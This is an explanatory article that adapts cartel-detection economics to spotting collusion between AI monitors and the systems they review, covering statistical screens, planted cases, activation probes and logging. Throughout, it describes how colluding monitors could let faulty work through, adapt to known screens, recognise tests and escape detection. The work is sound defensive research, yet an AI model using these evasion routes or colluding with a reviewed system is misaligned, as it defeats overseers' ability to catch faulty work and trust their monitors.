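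The firms held compulsory weekly meetings, where they announced every public tender and every private contract worth more than 20,000 francs and decided who would win each one. The main criteria were how much work a firm already had and, especially for contracts up to 500,000 francs, how close it was to the site. The first firm to prepare a quote for a private client usually got priority, which gave it a reason to disclose jobs that the others could not have observed. The members settled disputes by secret ballot and did not pay one another.

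Each firm had to calculate a full bid of its own before the group agreed on the winning price. Any firm whose bid was too low then raised it. Under the agreement, firms had to base losing bids on justifiable costs for every item and avoid identical amounts. Some losing bids were normally supposed to be good enough for the client to consider.

The cartel's control of the asphalt supply discouraged members from cheating. Asphalt has to reach the site within about an hour and a half, before it cools, and cartel members owned most of the plants that made it. The agreement forbade them to supply outsiders, so a firm that cheated risked being unable to build roads. A firm that resigned still had to support the others until they had won as much work as it had.

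The cartel ended after local politicians began to suspect that prices were too high. COMCO found that road-building prices were still rising in Ticino in 2002 while they fell in the rest of the country. The cartel reported itself before a new law introduced fines in April 2005, and so escaped penalties that Imhof estimates at roughly 30 million francs.

To estimate the damage, Imhof and colleagues compared 183 tenders from the cartel years with 40 from the year after, adjusting for distance, backlog and other differences. Their estimates of the overcharge start at 45%, well above the median of 25% that Harrington cites for cartels in general. As a check, they pretended that the cartel had begun only in 2002 and found no significant price change at that date. COMCO's own figures imply a similar overcharge. Winning bids fell to about 30% below the engineers' estimates, which had come to reflect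 cartel prices, so cartel prices were about 43% above the new ones.

### A cartel that followed costs

In Ticino, the firm with the lowest costs tended to win, as it would under competition. Machine-learning methods that used distance and backlog distinguished the winner from the runner-up about 70% of the time. Methods that used only signs of rotation, such as the time since a firm's last win, were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so a search for turn-taking would have found little.

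Distance also helped predict the ranking of all the bids. Porter and Zona, by contrast, found that the Long Island cartel's higher bids were unrelated to costs. The two results are not quite comparable, because the Ticino ranking includes the winning bids, which would follow costs even if the cover bids did not.

Imhof and colleagues then applied Bajari and Ye's two tests, which check whether firms' bids are independent and whether they respond alike to costs. They tested the 103 pairs of firms that had met in at least five rigged tenders, and every pair was colluding.

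| Pairs that failed | Cartel years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

Only four colluding pairs failed both tests, and 56 passed both. (A summary table in the paper swaps the figures for pairs that failed one test and pairs that failed neither, but the results for individual pairs add up to 56.) About five of 103 honest pairs would fail each test by chance, so the tests did detect something. But a larger share of pairs failed the exchangeability test after the cartel had ended than while it was running. The later sample is small, and many of its pairs had met only a few times.

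Even the 17 failures of independence may overstate what that test detected. Sixteen of them were negative correlations, and giving each contract its own constant pushes correlations below zero, as it did in Bajari and Ye's data. With about six bids per tender, correlations between honest firms would average roughly −0.2.

The cartel's rules explain the low detection rate. Suppose every firm calculates an honest bid and then multiplies it by 1.45. The logarithm of each bid, which the regression uses, rises by the same 0.37. The contract's constant absorbs that amount, so the firms' responses to costs and their residuals stay the same. Bajari and Ye had warned that a cartel could escape detection this way. The Ticino firms came close to this scheme without giving up any profit, because giving each job to the cheapest builder also maximises a cartel's profit.

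### What the spread of the bids revealed

Multiplying every bid by the same number would also defeat the spread screens, since the mean and the standard deviation would rise in proportion. Imhof proves this but argues that a real cartel can seldom do it, because clients have some idea of what a road should cost and the highest bids would look absurd.

Suppose three honest bids would be 100, 110 and 125 thousand francs, and the client would question anything above 135. If the cartel raised them all by 30%, the top bid would be 162.5. It has to keep its bids under the limit, perhaps at 126, 131 and 134, which lowers the coefficient of variation from 11.3% to 3.1%.

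The Ticino bids show this compression clearly. The table gives the average of each screen in four periods.

| Screen | 1995–1997 | 1998 (price war) | Cartel years | After the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 4.8% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Relative distance | 3.49 | 1.25 | 4.15 | 0.84 |
| Kurtosis | 2.38 | 0.40 | 2.71 | −0.08 |
| Skewness | −1.10 | −0.37 | −1.06 | 0.24 |

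The price-war year resembles the period after the cartel much more than it resembles the cartel years. The figures for 1995–1997 are closer to those from the cartel years, and Imhof thinks it very likely that the firms were already rigging some contracts then.

Imhof and colleagues conclude that these simple screens would probably have exposed the cartel, and recommend using both kinds of test. But the cartel's rules were meant to satisfy clients who read the bids for one job at a time. Nothing in the agreement suggests that the firms expected anyone to measure the spread of their bids across years. Firms that did expect it might have spaced their bids differently.

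### The missing close bids

There is some evidence that cartels adapt to screening. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) examined about 400 public works auctions held in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found signs of collusion. They calculated the gap between each bidder's bid and the lowest rival bid, as a share of the most the city was willing to pay. Almost no gaps were close to zero, and few winning bids were close to the city's maximum.

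A cartel that wanted to pass the spread screens would keep its bids apart. Firms respond to official thresholds in other settings. Ortner and colleagues cite research showing that mergers cluster just below the size at which regulators start to examine them.

They call their own evidence suggestive, and it does not show that screening caused the gap, which is better evidence of collusion than of adaptation. Ticino's cartel also left very few gaps below 2.5% between the two lowest bids, and it had the simpler motive of making sure its chosen firm won. Some of the same economists have suggested elsewhere that the pattern could arise when a go-between helps a cartel coordinate its bids.

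A gap between a firm's winning bids and the next-lowest bids is good evidence of collusion because an honest firm would raise its bids to close it. Suppose a firm wins 25 of 100 auctions and no rival ever comes within 1% of its winning bids. It could raise every bid by almost 1%, win the same 25 contracts and earn more. Even if a 1% increase lost the firm a few contracts, its profit would rise whatever its costs are, as long as it lost less than 1% of its wins, because it would have more revenue and less work to pay for.

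A cartel that spreads out its bids to pass a test for close bids may therefore fail a test for missing ones.

### A screen that strengthens a cartel

Some screens do harm. Ortner and colleagues give an example in which a regulator looks for sudden changes in price.

Suppose two firms with no costs bid repeatedly for contracts worth at most 100 to the buyer. If both bid 100, each earns 50 per contract on average. A firm that undercuts the other earns almost 100 once, after which they compete and earn nothing. If each firm values income from the next contract at 40% of income from the current one, continuing to collude is worth 50 + 20 + 8 and so on, or about 83. This is less than the gain from undercutting, so both firms prefer to undercut and no cartel can last.

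Now the regulator announces that it will fine both firms if the price changes suddenly. Undercutting would start a price war, the price would drop, and both firms would be fined. If the fine is large enough, neither firm dares to undercut, so the screen makes a cartel possible where there was none.

An operator could make the same mistake with a change-point test. Withdrawing every monitor whose miss rate changed abruptly would penalise a previously lenient monitor for becoming honest. The operator should act only on increases in the miss rate.

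### Safe tests

A *safe test* is one that an honest firm passes almost surely, whatever its costs and whatever its rivals do. In Ortner and colleagues' formal version, a firm that competes throughout *M* monitored auctions must satisfy

probability of passing ≥ 1 − *G*(*M*),

where *G*(*M*) shrinks to zero as *M* grows.

The definition protects honest firms directly, and it also stops a cartel from using the test to threaten its members. The price-jump screen helped the cartel because a firm that defected could not avoid the fine. With a safe test, a firm that leaves the cartel and bids competitively from then on is almost certain to pass, even if its former partners try to make it look guilty. Ortner and colleagues prove that, as the monitored period grows, safe tests allow essentially no collusion that was not possible without them.

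Their test for close bids shows where such a guarantee comes from. Preparing a bid cost between 2.2% and 3.9% of the engineer's estimate in one study of Californian highway contracts. If bidding costs at least 2% of the contract's maximum price, an honest firm bids only when it would make at least that much by winning. Cutting its bid by 0.1% would give up at most a twentieth of that margin, so the firm would cut its bid if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than five percentage points. An honest firm should therefore lose by 0.1% or less in no more than 5% of auctions, and a test that allows 10% is safe.

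This test can also make collusion unprofitable. Two firms that collude by both bidding the maximum price tie every time and fail the test. The loser cannot bid above the maximum, so to pass, the winner usually has to lower its bid by a little over 0.1%.

That loss is tiny, but it can prevent collusion if the firms were only just patient enough to collude. If later profits shrink slightly, a firm has less to lose by undercutting, so the cartel can sustain only a slightly lower price today. The lower price means that firms also had less to lose by undercutting in the previous auction. With a bidding cost of 2%, the shortfall grows by about 2% with each earlier auction, until collusion is not worth starting. Firms that care more about the future could probably absorb the loss and keep colluding.

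A safe screen can still miss most collusion. Ortner and colleagues count Bajari and Ye's independence test as safe if its assumptions about costs hold, yet 83% of Ticino's colluding pairs passed it. They consider the usual spread screens unsafe because those screens assess a whole tender and can implicate an honest firm that bid against a cartel, but the spread screens did distinguish the Ticino periods. An authority can run an unsafe screen first and act only if the bidders also fail a safe test. This combination is safe, though it can catch no more than the safe test would alone.

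### Safe tests for monitors

The natural equivalent for a monitor is a test that it will almost surely pass if it scores each item as accurately as it can, regardless of its blind spots or what the other monitors do. Several of the screens described earlier do not meet this standard. An honest monitor with a blind spot can fail the seven-miss rule, and becomes more likely to fail it as the operator collects more data. Honest monitors can also fail tests of independence, because honest models share errors.

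A test that compares each monitor with the majority is worse. If three of the four monitors are colluding, the honest one will stand out whenever it flags their partner's work. An operator that withdrew the outlier would be punishing it for not colluding, which would help the colluders enforce their arrangement.

Shuffling the names on planted cases comes closest to a safe test. If the operator assigned the names at random, a monitor that ignores them will fail at the 0.25% limit at most 0.25% of the time, however weak it is and whatever the other monitors do. The operator can lower the limit as the record grows, and a monitor that consistently favours one name will still fail eventually.

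### What it costs to pass several screens

Each additional screen reduces the share of faults that colluders can let through without being flagged. In one month, with 20 planted cases per pair, a monitor could miss about a third of the faults under its partner's name and still have an even chance of passing the seven-miss rule. Over a year, with 240 cases and the same 0.25% limit, the operator would flag 39 misses or more. To have an even chance of passing, the monitor would have to keep its miss rate to about 16%, only six percentage points above the honest rate.

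A check on severity narrows the colluders' choice further. The honest monitor in the earlier example scored five faults, from the most minor to the most dangerous, at 35, 51, 62, 78 and 90. If scores must rise with severity at the normal rate, the most dangerous fault can fall below the threshold of 50 only if all five do, and then the monitor would be caught by its miss count. Under both screens, colluders could expect to let minor faults through for a while, but few dangerous ones.

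How much colluders must give up to pass a screen depends on the screen. Ticino's firms passed the cost-based tests without losing any profit because their most profitable arrangement already followed costs. The most useful screens for a monitor are ones it can pass only by doing its job, such as accuracy on planted cases. But these screens limit its behaviour on real work only to the extent that it treats planted and real cases alike.

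### Secret and published screens

Imhof recommends that authorities screen in secret and use public data, so that collecting it does not alert the cartel. In Ortner and colleagues' model, the firms know exactly which test they face, and a safe test is still worth running. But any cartel that survives will have adapted to pass, so the test should almost never flag anyone. A published screen that flags nobody is therefore weak evidence that nobody is colluding.

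Screening methods may be hard to keep secret from an AI model, because the papers that describe them are public and the model may have learned about them in training. An operator can more easily keep its random choices secret, including which cases it planted, whose names it put on them and when it will recheck real work. It can replace these choices every month, whereas a method stays known once it leaks. Ortner and colleagues note that their main results also hold when the date of the test is random.

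The operator might also choose its screens at random. If it has four and runs one each month, a monitor that has adapted to three of them has about a 3% chance of avoiding the fourth for a whole year.

Running all four screens every month is better still, although each test must then be stricter. With 20 pairs there are 80 tests, so keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a limit of about 0.06% for each. The miss-count rule must rise from seven misses to eight, which reduces its power against monitors that miss 40% from 75% to 58%. That is still far more than the 19% monthly chance of detection when the operator uses the seven-miss rule in only one month out of four. Screens that run on existing records take almost no extra work, so randomisation makes more sense for labour-intensive checks, such as having someone reread real work.

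The operator could also keep one screen secret and use it only to check whether pairs that pass the known screens look equally normal on it. The operator would never act on that screen's results in a way that revealed them.

### Training on a screen's results

A developer with a screen for collusion will be tempted to reward monitors during training for passing it. This may make some monitors more honest and others only better at passing, and the screen cannot distinguish between them.

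Selection can have this effect even if no monitor intends it. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a monitor, ten of which collude. Five of the ten miss 40% of planted cases under their partner's name, and the other five miss only 15%. The developer discards every version that fails the seven-miss rule, then repeats the test with new cases.

| Round | Colluding versions at the start | Share of them that the screen catches |
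|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 39% |
| Second | 6.1 | 17% |
| Third | 5.1 | 7% |

After two rounds, the developer has removed about half of the colluding versions, including nearly all the blatant ones. But the screen now has almost no chance of catching the rest, so a clean result in the third round would be falsely reassuring. Training could have a stronger effect than selection, because it changes the monitors instead of choosing among them.

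An operator that retrains each flagged monitor until it passes gradually ends up in the same position. It should keep some screens and some planted cases entirely out of training and selection, and record which ones it has used. When designing the reward, following Luo and colleagues' evidence-based method is safer than rewarding monitors for looking independent of their partners.

### Are current models becoming harder to monitor?

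The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening in frontier models. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

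The finding concerns how easily a monitor can oversee another system. It is not evidence that monitors collude with the systems they oversee, or that models adapt to statistical screens, but it weakens the assumption that colluders would be careless. Screens that compare scores with known answers should hold up better than those that rely on a monitor's written reasons, because they do not depend on a model describing its own conduct accurately.

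### Where the comparison with cartels is too kind

Ticino's seventeen rival firms needed weekly meetings, a rule book and control of the asphalt supply to keep colluding, and all of these left traces. Copies of one AI model may not need any of them. If the copies have the same aims and respond to a situation in the same way, each might predict what the others will do without communicating. Most of the colluding pairs in Cahyono's experiments also had no explicit agreement, although they had learned to collude from feedback.

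Copies of a model do not coordinate automatically. In the simulated auctions described earlier, bids from agents built on the same model were only slightly correlated after controlling for the facts of each auction. But those agents had no shared goal that coordination would have served, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

If colluders never meet, there may be no messages to find and no start date for a change-point test to locate. There may also be no one with a reason to confess. Members of Ticino's cartel reported it to avoid fines, but a copy with the same aims as its partner has no separate interest to protect.

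The theory of safe tests also applies less well here. In Ortner and colleagues' example, collusion breaks down because each firm has an incentive to undercut the other, and a small loss of future profit is enough to make it do so. A monitor and a system that have the same goal lack that incentive. Screens can still reduce the amount of faulty work they let through, but cannot be expected to turn them against each other.

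## Checking a flagged pair

A pair flagged by a screen may have an innocent explanation. The monitor may have had bad luck or hard cases, or it may have a blind spot. An investigator can test these explanations in order from the least effort to the most, starting with another look at the same items and ending with the models' internals. Monitor C, from the permutation test, is a good example of a monitor to check this way. It missed eight of the 20 planted cases that carried system 5's name and only seven of the other 80.

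### Reviewing the same items again

The easiest check is to give the eight missed cases to other monitors. If they flag most of the cases, the faults were detectable, and the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain why monitor C missed them.

Even honest monitors are likely to miss more than 10% of these cases, because cases that one monitor has missed are harder than average. With the earlier mix of easy and hard cases, hard ones make up 60% of an honest monitor's misses. Another honest monitor would miss about 20% of the same cases, or one or two of the eight. If monitors related to monitor C miss most of the eight and an unrelated monitor catches them, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation.

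A person should also read the cases. This takes more work, but it can reveal a mistake in the answer key. Whoever planted the cases may have labelled sound code as faulty, or the fault may be so minor that a low score was right.

The operator can also have monitor C score the eight cases again in new conversations, once with system 5's name and once without it. Both versions are necessary because a monitor will catch some faults on a second reading by chance. Suppose it misses seven cases with the name and only one of those seven without it. If the name made no difference, all six changes would go in that direction only about 1.6% of the time. This would be evidence against a blind spot, since the monitor found six of the faults without the name, but it would not distinguish coordination from favouritism toward a related model.

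### Sending fresh planted cases

Monitor C's pair was flagged because it stood out among 20 pairs, so part of its excess is probably luck. Testing the pair on new cases avoids this selection bias, because those cases played no part in flagging it.

Suppose the operator plants 40 new cases under system 5's name. Because it is now testing only one pair, it can use a looser limit than before, and the pair fails if it misses eight or more cases. An honest pair that misses 10% of cases would fail about 4.2% of the time, while a colluding pair that misses 30% would fail 94% of the time. If one pair in 200 colludes, about 95% of the pairs that fail both this test and the seven-miss rule are colluding, compared with 45% of those that fail the seven-miss rule alone.

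That figure assumes that honest pairs have no blind spots, but a blind spot would cause the same misses again. The operator should therefore also plant the same 40 faults under other systems' names. A monitor with a blind spot will miss them at about the same rate under every name.

A monitor may also recognise planted cases as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did best. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such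 as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

Tests built from real work are much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. The share of these conversations that GPT-5.2 classified as evaluations was within 2.6 times the share for real traffic. For coding agents, they also had to simulate the output of the agents' tools. When they gave the simulator more to work from, including the original files and records of past tool calls, a model shown one real and one simulated run picked the real one only about half the time.

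An operator can do something similar by inserting faults into sound code that system 5 submitted. This would also preserve any identifying mark that system 5 leaves in all its work, though not one that it adds only to get something passed. Neither study tested monitors, so neither shows that a monitor would score a case differently after recognising it as a test. But a monitor might, so a good result on fresh planted cases does not clear a pair, although a bad result still counts against it.

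### Swapping one member of the pair

An operator that always has monitor C review system 5 on real work cannot tell whether a high miss rate is due to the monitor, the system or the combination. Psychologists have the same problem when people rate one another. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* sets out their standard model, which has the same structure as the model of misses.

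*ARRMA* notes that if two people respond only to each other, researchers cannot separate the effects of the rater, the person rated and the specific pair. *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* adds that researchers need at least two observations of each pair to separate the pair's effect from measurement error.

To get the missing comparison, the operator swaps monitors for a month. Another monitor reviews system 5's work and monitor C reviews a different system, while an independent reviewer rechecks a random sample of all the reviewed work.

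| Monitor C's misses on its new system | The new monitor's misses on system 5 | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Something specific to the old pair |
| High | Normal | Monitor C is weak or generally lenient |
| Normal | High | System 5's faults are hard to find |
| High | High | Work has become harder everywhere, or both problems exist |

A monitor that learned from feedback to be lenient would probably produce the second row, since Cahyono's colluding agents kept accepting unchecked work from new partners. In the first row, the old pair may have coordinated, but a blind spot that only those two models share would produce the same result.

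The operator should also count the faulty items system 5 submits. A blind spot in monitor C cannot affect what system 5 writes, so if system 5 submits fewer faults while monitor C is away, coordination becomes much more likely. This test works only if the tasks are comparable in both periods and system 5 can tell who is reviewing it.

Assigning monitors at random is a milder step than replacing one, and an operator can take it before the investigation is complete. In a model of scientific peer review, *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) found that random assignment cut the success rate of the strongest collusion strategy from 67.3% to 31.1%. Honest reviewers still got 96.8% of the best possible match quality in the papers they were assigned.

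### Looking inside the models

The most demanding check is to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate something about the model, such as whether it is lying. This check requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model from its developer usually can't run it.

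To build a probe for collusion, researchers record activations from agents they know to be colluding and agents they know to be honest. They then fit a logistic regression, whose weights define a direction *d* that best separates the two groups. A new agent with activations *z* gets the score

*s* = *z* · *d*,

which is higher the more its activations resemble those of the colluders.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for such probes, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Its Core part has 50 scenarios in which a four-agent committee chooses between two options. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The Transfer part uses different situations, such as sabotaged code review. In the Stego part, one blackjack player covertly signals the card count to another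 through table talk.

The researchers trained probes only on Core and combined the agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score, or the average of the top two minus the average of the others. On all four open-weight models they tested, AUROC reached 1.00 on unseen Core topics, and the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego. Detection was harder in transfer, where the best method caught only 38% of collusion runs with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

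### What the probes detect

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this in November 2026 by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it.

The benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. In the main experiments, three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. The number of colluders ranges from one to all but one. The code-review episodes most closely resemble AI monitoring, because the colluders try to get a review board to approve a code change with a hidden flaw.

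A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector from its description, and it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe by including refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence stating that they had declined, so the probe might have been detecting that sentence. When they removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public statements again, AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less on code review, to 0.75, and on two larger models, to 0.77 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on inputs with these parts removed. Even so, most of its success seems to have come from detecting the instruction.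 The probe also flagged 59% of runs in which agents had the instruction but did not act on it.

The timing of the score also matters. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but finds nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore compared detectors before the vote and counted failed attempts at collusion as well as successful ones.

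| Detector, scored before the committee vote | AUROC | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by NARCBench's method | 0.78 | 6% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.68 | 20% |
| Best language-model judge | 0.67 | 25% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 0.91 | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 0.99 | 86% |

Detectors that read only the discussion did badly largely because there was little to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote.

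The probe trained on free choices is the most interesting one for an investigator. Its training examples all had the same prompt, which described the scheme and let each agent decide whether to join, so the probe could learn only what distinguished agents that joined from those that refused. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the comparison of colluders and refusers, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. So the activations contain some trace of the decision. But the probe caught only 45% of attempts, too few for a dependable alarm, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly.

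A monitor that acquired its aims in training would have no instruction to detect. To imitate this case, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a copy of the model on colluders' replies, so that it pushed for the wrong option without being instructed to. The probe trained with refusers had an AUROC of 0.995 for separating these agents from copies fine-tuned on honest coordination. But the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the main experiments flagged 21% of runs with the honest fine-tuned copies and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. The free-choice probe gave no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with a trained-in goal. The test used only ten scenarios, and the fine-tuned agents voted for the target quite openly.

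Probes have done worse on collusion that nobody instructed. Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, on records from the game in which two agents approve each other's unchecked work. A simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 on the same records. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of combining scores on this game and got AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73.

A high probe score for a flagged monitor is therefore a reason to look for a hidden instruction or goal, such as one an attacker slipped into its input, but it does not show that the monitor acted on that instruction or goal. A low score does not rule out collusion, particularly if the monitor may have learned to collude by itself.

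### Searching for a group of unknown size

More agents than the flagged pair may be involved, and an investigator seldom knows how many. *Scan statistics*, which statisticians first developed to find unusual clusters on maps, search every possible group. Mohsin and Rahman's version gives a group *C*, taken from *n* agents, the score

*S*(*C*) = (average score inside *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/(*n* − |*C*|)),

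where |*C*| is the number of agents in the group. The denominator allows for the fact that averages over fewer agents vary more by chance. The group with the highest *S* is the suspect, and the operator raises an alarm if its *S* exceeds a threshold set on honest groups.

Suppose five agents have probe scores of 3.1, 2.8, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. There are 30 possible groups, but the best group of any size consists of the highest scorers, so only four need checking.

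| Suspected group | Average inside | Average outside | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top agent | 3.10 | 0.78 | 2.08 |
| Top two | 2.95 | 0.10 | 3.12 |
| Top three | 2.10 | −0.05 | 2.36 |
| Top four | 1.60 | −0.20 | 1.61 |

Mohsin and Rahman's scan picks the two agents with the highest scores. With the probe trained on refusers, it identified the colluders almost perfectly before the vote, without needing their number as an input. NARCBench's rule of comparing the top two agents with the rest did much worse on larger groups. But the scan depends on the quality of the scores it uses, and here it mostly found the agents that held the instruction.

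The method does not require activations. An operator could subtract each of the four monitors' usual number of misses from its misses on one system, then scan the results. But the scan needs a monitor outside the group for comparison, so it would not detect four monitors that all favoured the same system equally. To detect that, the operator still needs the test of the system's total misses.

### Comparing agents without labelled examples

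Probes need examples of known collusion, which operators rarely have. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that doesn't need such examples. It uses a technique that translates a model's activations into a weighted list of words the model is disposed to say. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions.

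J-PACT searches for concepts that two agents share and the others lack, rather than for particular words. If a concept has shares *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ in two agents' lists, the strength of their connection through that concept is √(*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ). J-PACT subtracts the average strength of the connections through the same concept between those two agents and all the others, and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose a concept makes up 9% of one agent's list, 4% of a second agent's and 1% of each of two others'. The connection between the first two is √(0.09 × 0.04), or 0.06. Their connections with the other two average 0.025, so the pair scores 0.035 on this concept. Subtracting the average removes concepts that all the agents share because of the task and leaves what the two share only with each other. The pair's overall score is its average across concepts, and the highest-scoring pair is the suspect.

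| Part of NARCBench | J-PACT, AUROC | NARCBench probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Stego | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.729 |

These are averages over four models. On Core, J-PACT improved from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three, so it benefits from a longer record. It failed on Transfer because it assumes that no honest pair of agents has more in common than any other. In Transfer the agents have different roles, such as developer and reviewer, and two reviewers naturally share concepts that the developer does not.

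The same assumption makes J-PACT a poor fit for a monitor and the system it reviews, which always have different roles and often run on different models. It suits several copies of one monitor reading the same item better. With four copies, it can split them into two pairs, one of which is colluding, but it can't tell which, because each pair is the other's comparison group. Molinari and Bettineschi also used NARCBench's instructed colluders and did not test agents that refuse the instruction to collude, so J-PACT may also be detecting the instruction rather than the collusion.

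### Validating a screen

Mohsin and Rahman turned their findings into controls for evaluating detectors, and most of these controls apply equally to screens that use only scores.

The honest examples should include honest coordination. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents a private channel and a legitimate reason to confer. A detector that flagged those agents would be useless in a workplace where agents cooperate. The honest pairs used to validate a screen for monitors should include models from the same family, monitors that legitimately exchange notes on scoring, and monitors that refused an instruction to favour a system. A false-alarm rate based only on unrelated models that never communicate will be too low.

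Researchers should count every attempt, including failed ones, when they measure a detector's power. Of the 1,000 committee attempts, 412 succeeded. A detector that caught all the successes and none of the failures would have 41% power, but it would seem to have 100% if researchers counted only successes. Likewise, an operator that instructs 50 monitors to favour one system should count every monitor that tries, even if another reviewer stops its partner's work.

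The operator should also score each pair before it knows the outcome. If it labels a pair as colluding because seven faults got through, a screen that counts misses will look perfect, as the rule that used the votes did. The label has to come from something else, such as a record of which monitors the operator instructed and what they agreed to do.

A simple baseline can reveal other shortcuts. Mohsin and Rahman separated instructed colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883 using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. An operator could similarly check whether the number of reviews or file length predicts its labels as well as the screen does.

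Finally, measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest examples. NARCBench's Transfer and Stego parts have at most 36 honest runs each, so a 1% false-alarm rate on either part means no false alarms. An operator that sees no false alarms among 300 independent honest pairs can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. For the 0.25% limit, it would need about 1,200 such pairs without a false alarm.

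### When to replace a monitor

An operator can replace a monitor for poor accuracy without proving anything about its aims. Proof of coordination matters more when deciding whether to take further steps, such as investigating the monitored system or withdrawing other copies of the monitor.

The evidence should be strongest when several checks agree, and a high probe score alone should not be enough. There would be a good case against monitor C if a person and an unrelated monitor readily found the faults it missed, if it missed the same kinds of fault in new cases under system 5's name but not under other names, and if both members of the pair behaved normally after a swap. If system 5 also submitted fewer faults while monitor C was away, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

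How certain the operator must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Rose and colleagues' framework weighs the two kinds of error:

expected cost = *c*₀ × P(false alarm) + *c*₁ × P(missed collusion),

where *c*₀ is the cost of acting against an honest monitor and *c*₁ the cost of leaving a colluding one in place. For a pair that has a probability *p* of colluding, acting is cheaper on average when

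*p* > *c*₀ / (*c*₀ + *c*₁).

If reassigning system 5's work would do a ninth as much harm as leaving a colluder in place, the operator should reassign it once *p* exceeds 10%. If replacing the monitor would do as much harm as leaving the colluder, *p* must exceed 50%. Withdrawing every copy of the model might do nine times as much harm, so *p* would have to exceed 90%. A flag from the seven-miss rule alone means a 45% chance of collusion, which would justify reassigning the work but not replacing the monitor.

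Besides paying for a new monitor, an operator that acts on a false accusation may lose an accurate reviewer. The replacement has no track record, so the operator will need months of planted cases to know it as well as it knew the old monitor. If the real cause was a blind spot, a replacement from the same family will probably have it too, and faulty work will keep getting through after everyone believes the problem is solved.

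## What deployment logs must record

The checks on monitor C all depended on records, such as the name on each planted case and how hard the case was. Competition authorities have to work with whatever records buyers and firms kept, but an operator of AI monitors can decide in advance what to record. It needs to do so because it can't reconstruct much of this information later. According to Abrantes-Metz, a good screen requires, among other things, a view of how the cheating would affect the available data. The operator can therefore start from the tests and log the data each one needs.

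### Fields and the tests that need them

| Field | What to record | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | The raw number, with refusals and errors marked separately | Tests for compressed scores and for bunching below the threshold |
| Flagging threshold | The value in force at the time of the review | The bunching test and the test for a jump at the threshold |
| Unflagged work | Every item that a monitor passed or never received | Every estimate of a miss rate |
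| Planted cases | Which items the operator planted, and the name on each, stored where neither model can read them | The miss-count rule and the test that shuffles names |
| Case features | Difficulty, severity, kind of fault and programming language, all recorded before the review | The interaction model and the check of scores against severity |
| Later ground truth | Whether the work proved faulty, who decided, and why they rechecked it | Miss rates on real work |
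| Assignment | Which monitor got the item, and each monitor's odds of getting it | Rotation tests and the test for faulty work on one monitor's watch |
| Models | The version, developer and ancestry of both models | Thresholds calibrated on related models, and the effective number of monitors |
| Time and order | When each item arrived and when the monitor scored it | The change-point test and the test for repeated misses by one monitor |
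| Material reviewed | What the monitor received and which files it opened | Telling a monitor that misreported a fault from one that never looked |
| Messages and memory | Messages between the models, shared notes, and feedback to either one | The search for an agreement, and the dating of learned leniency |
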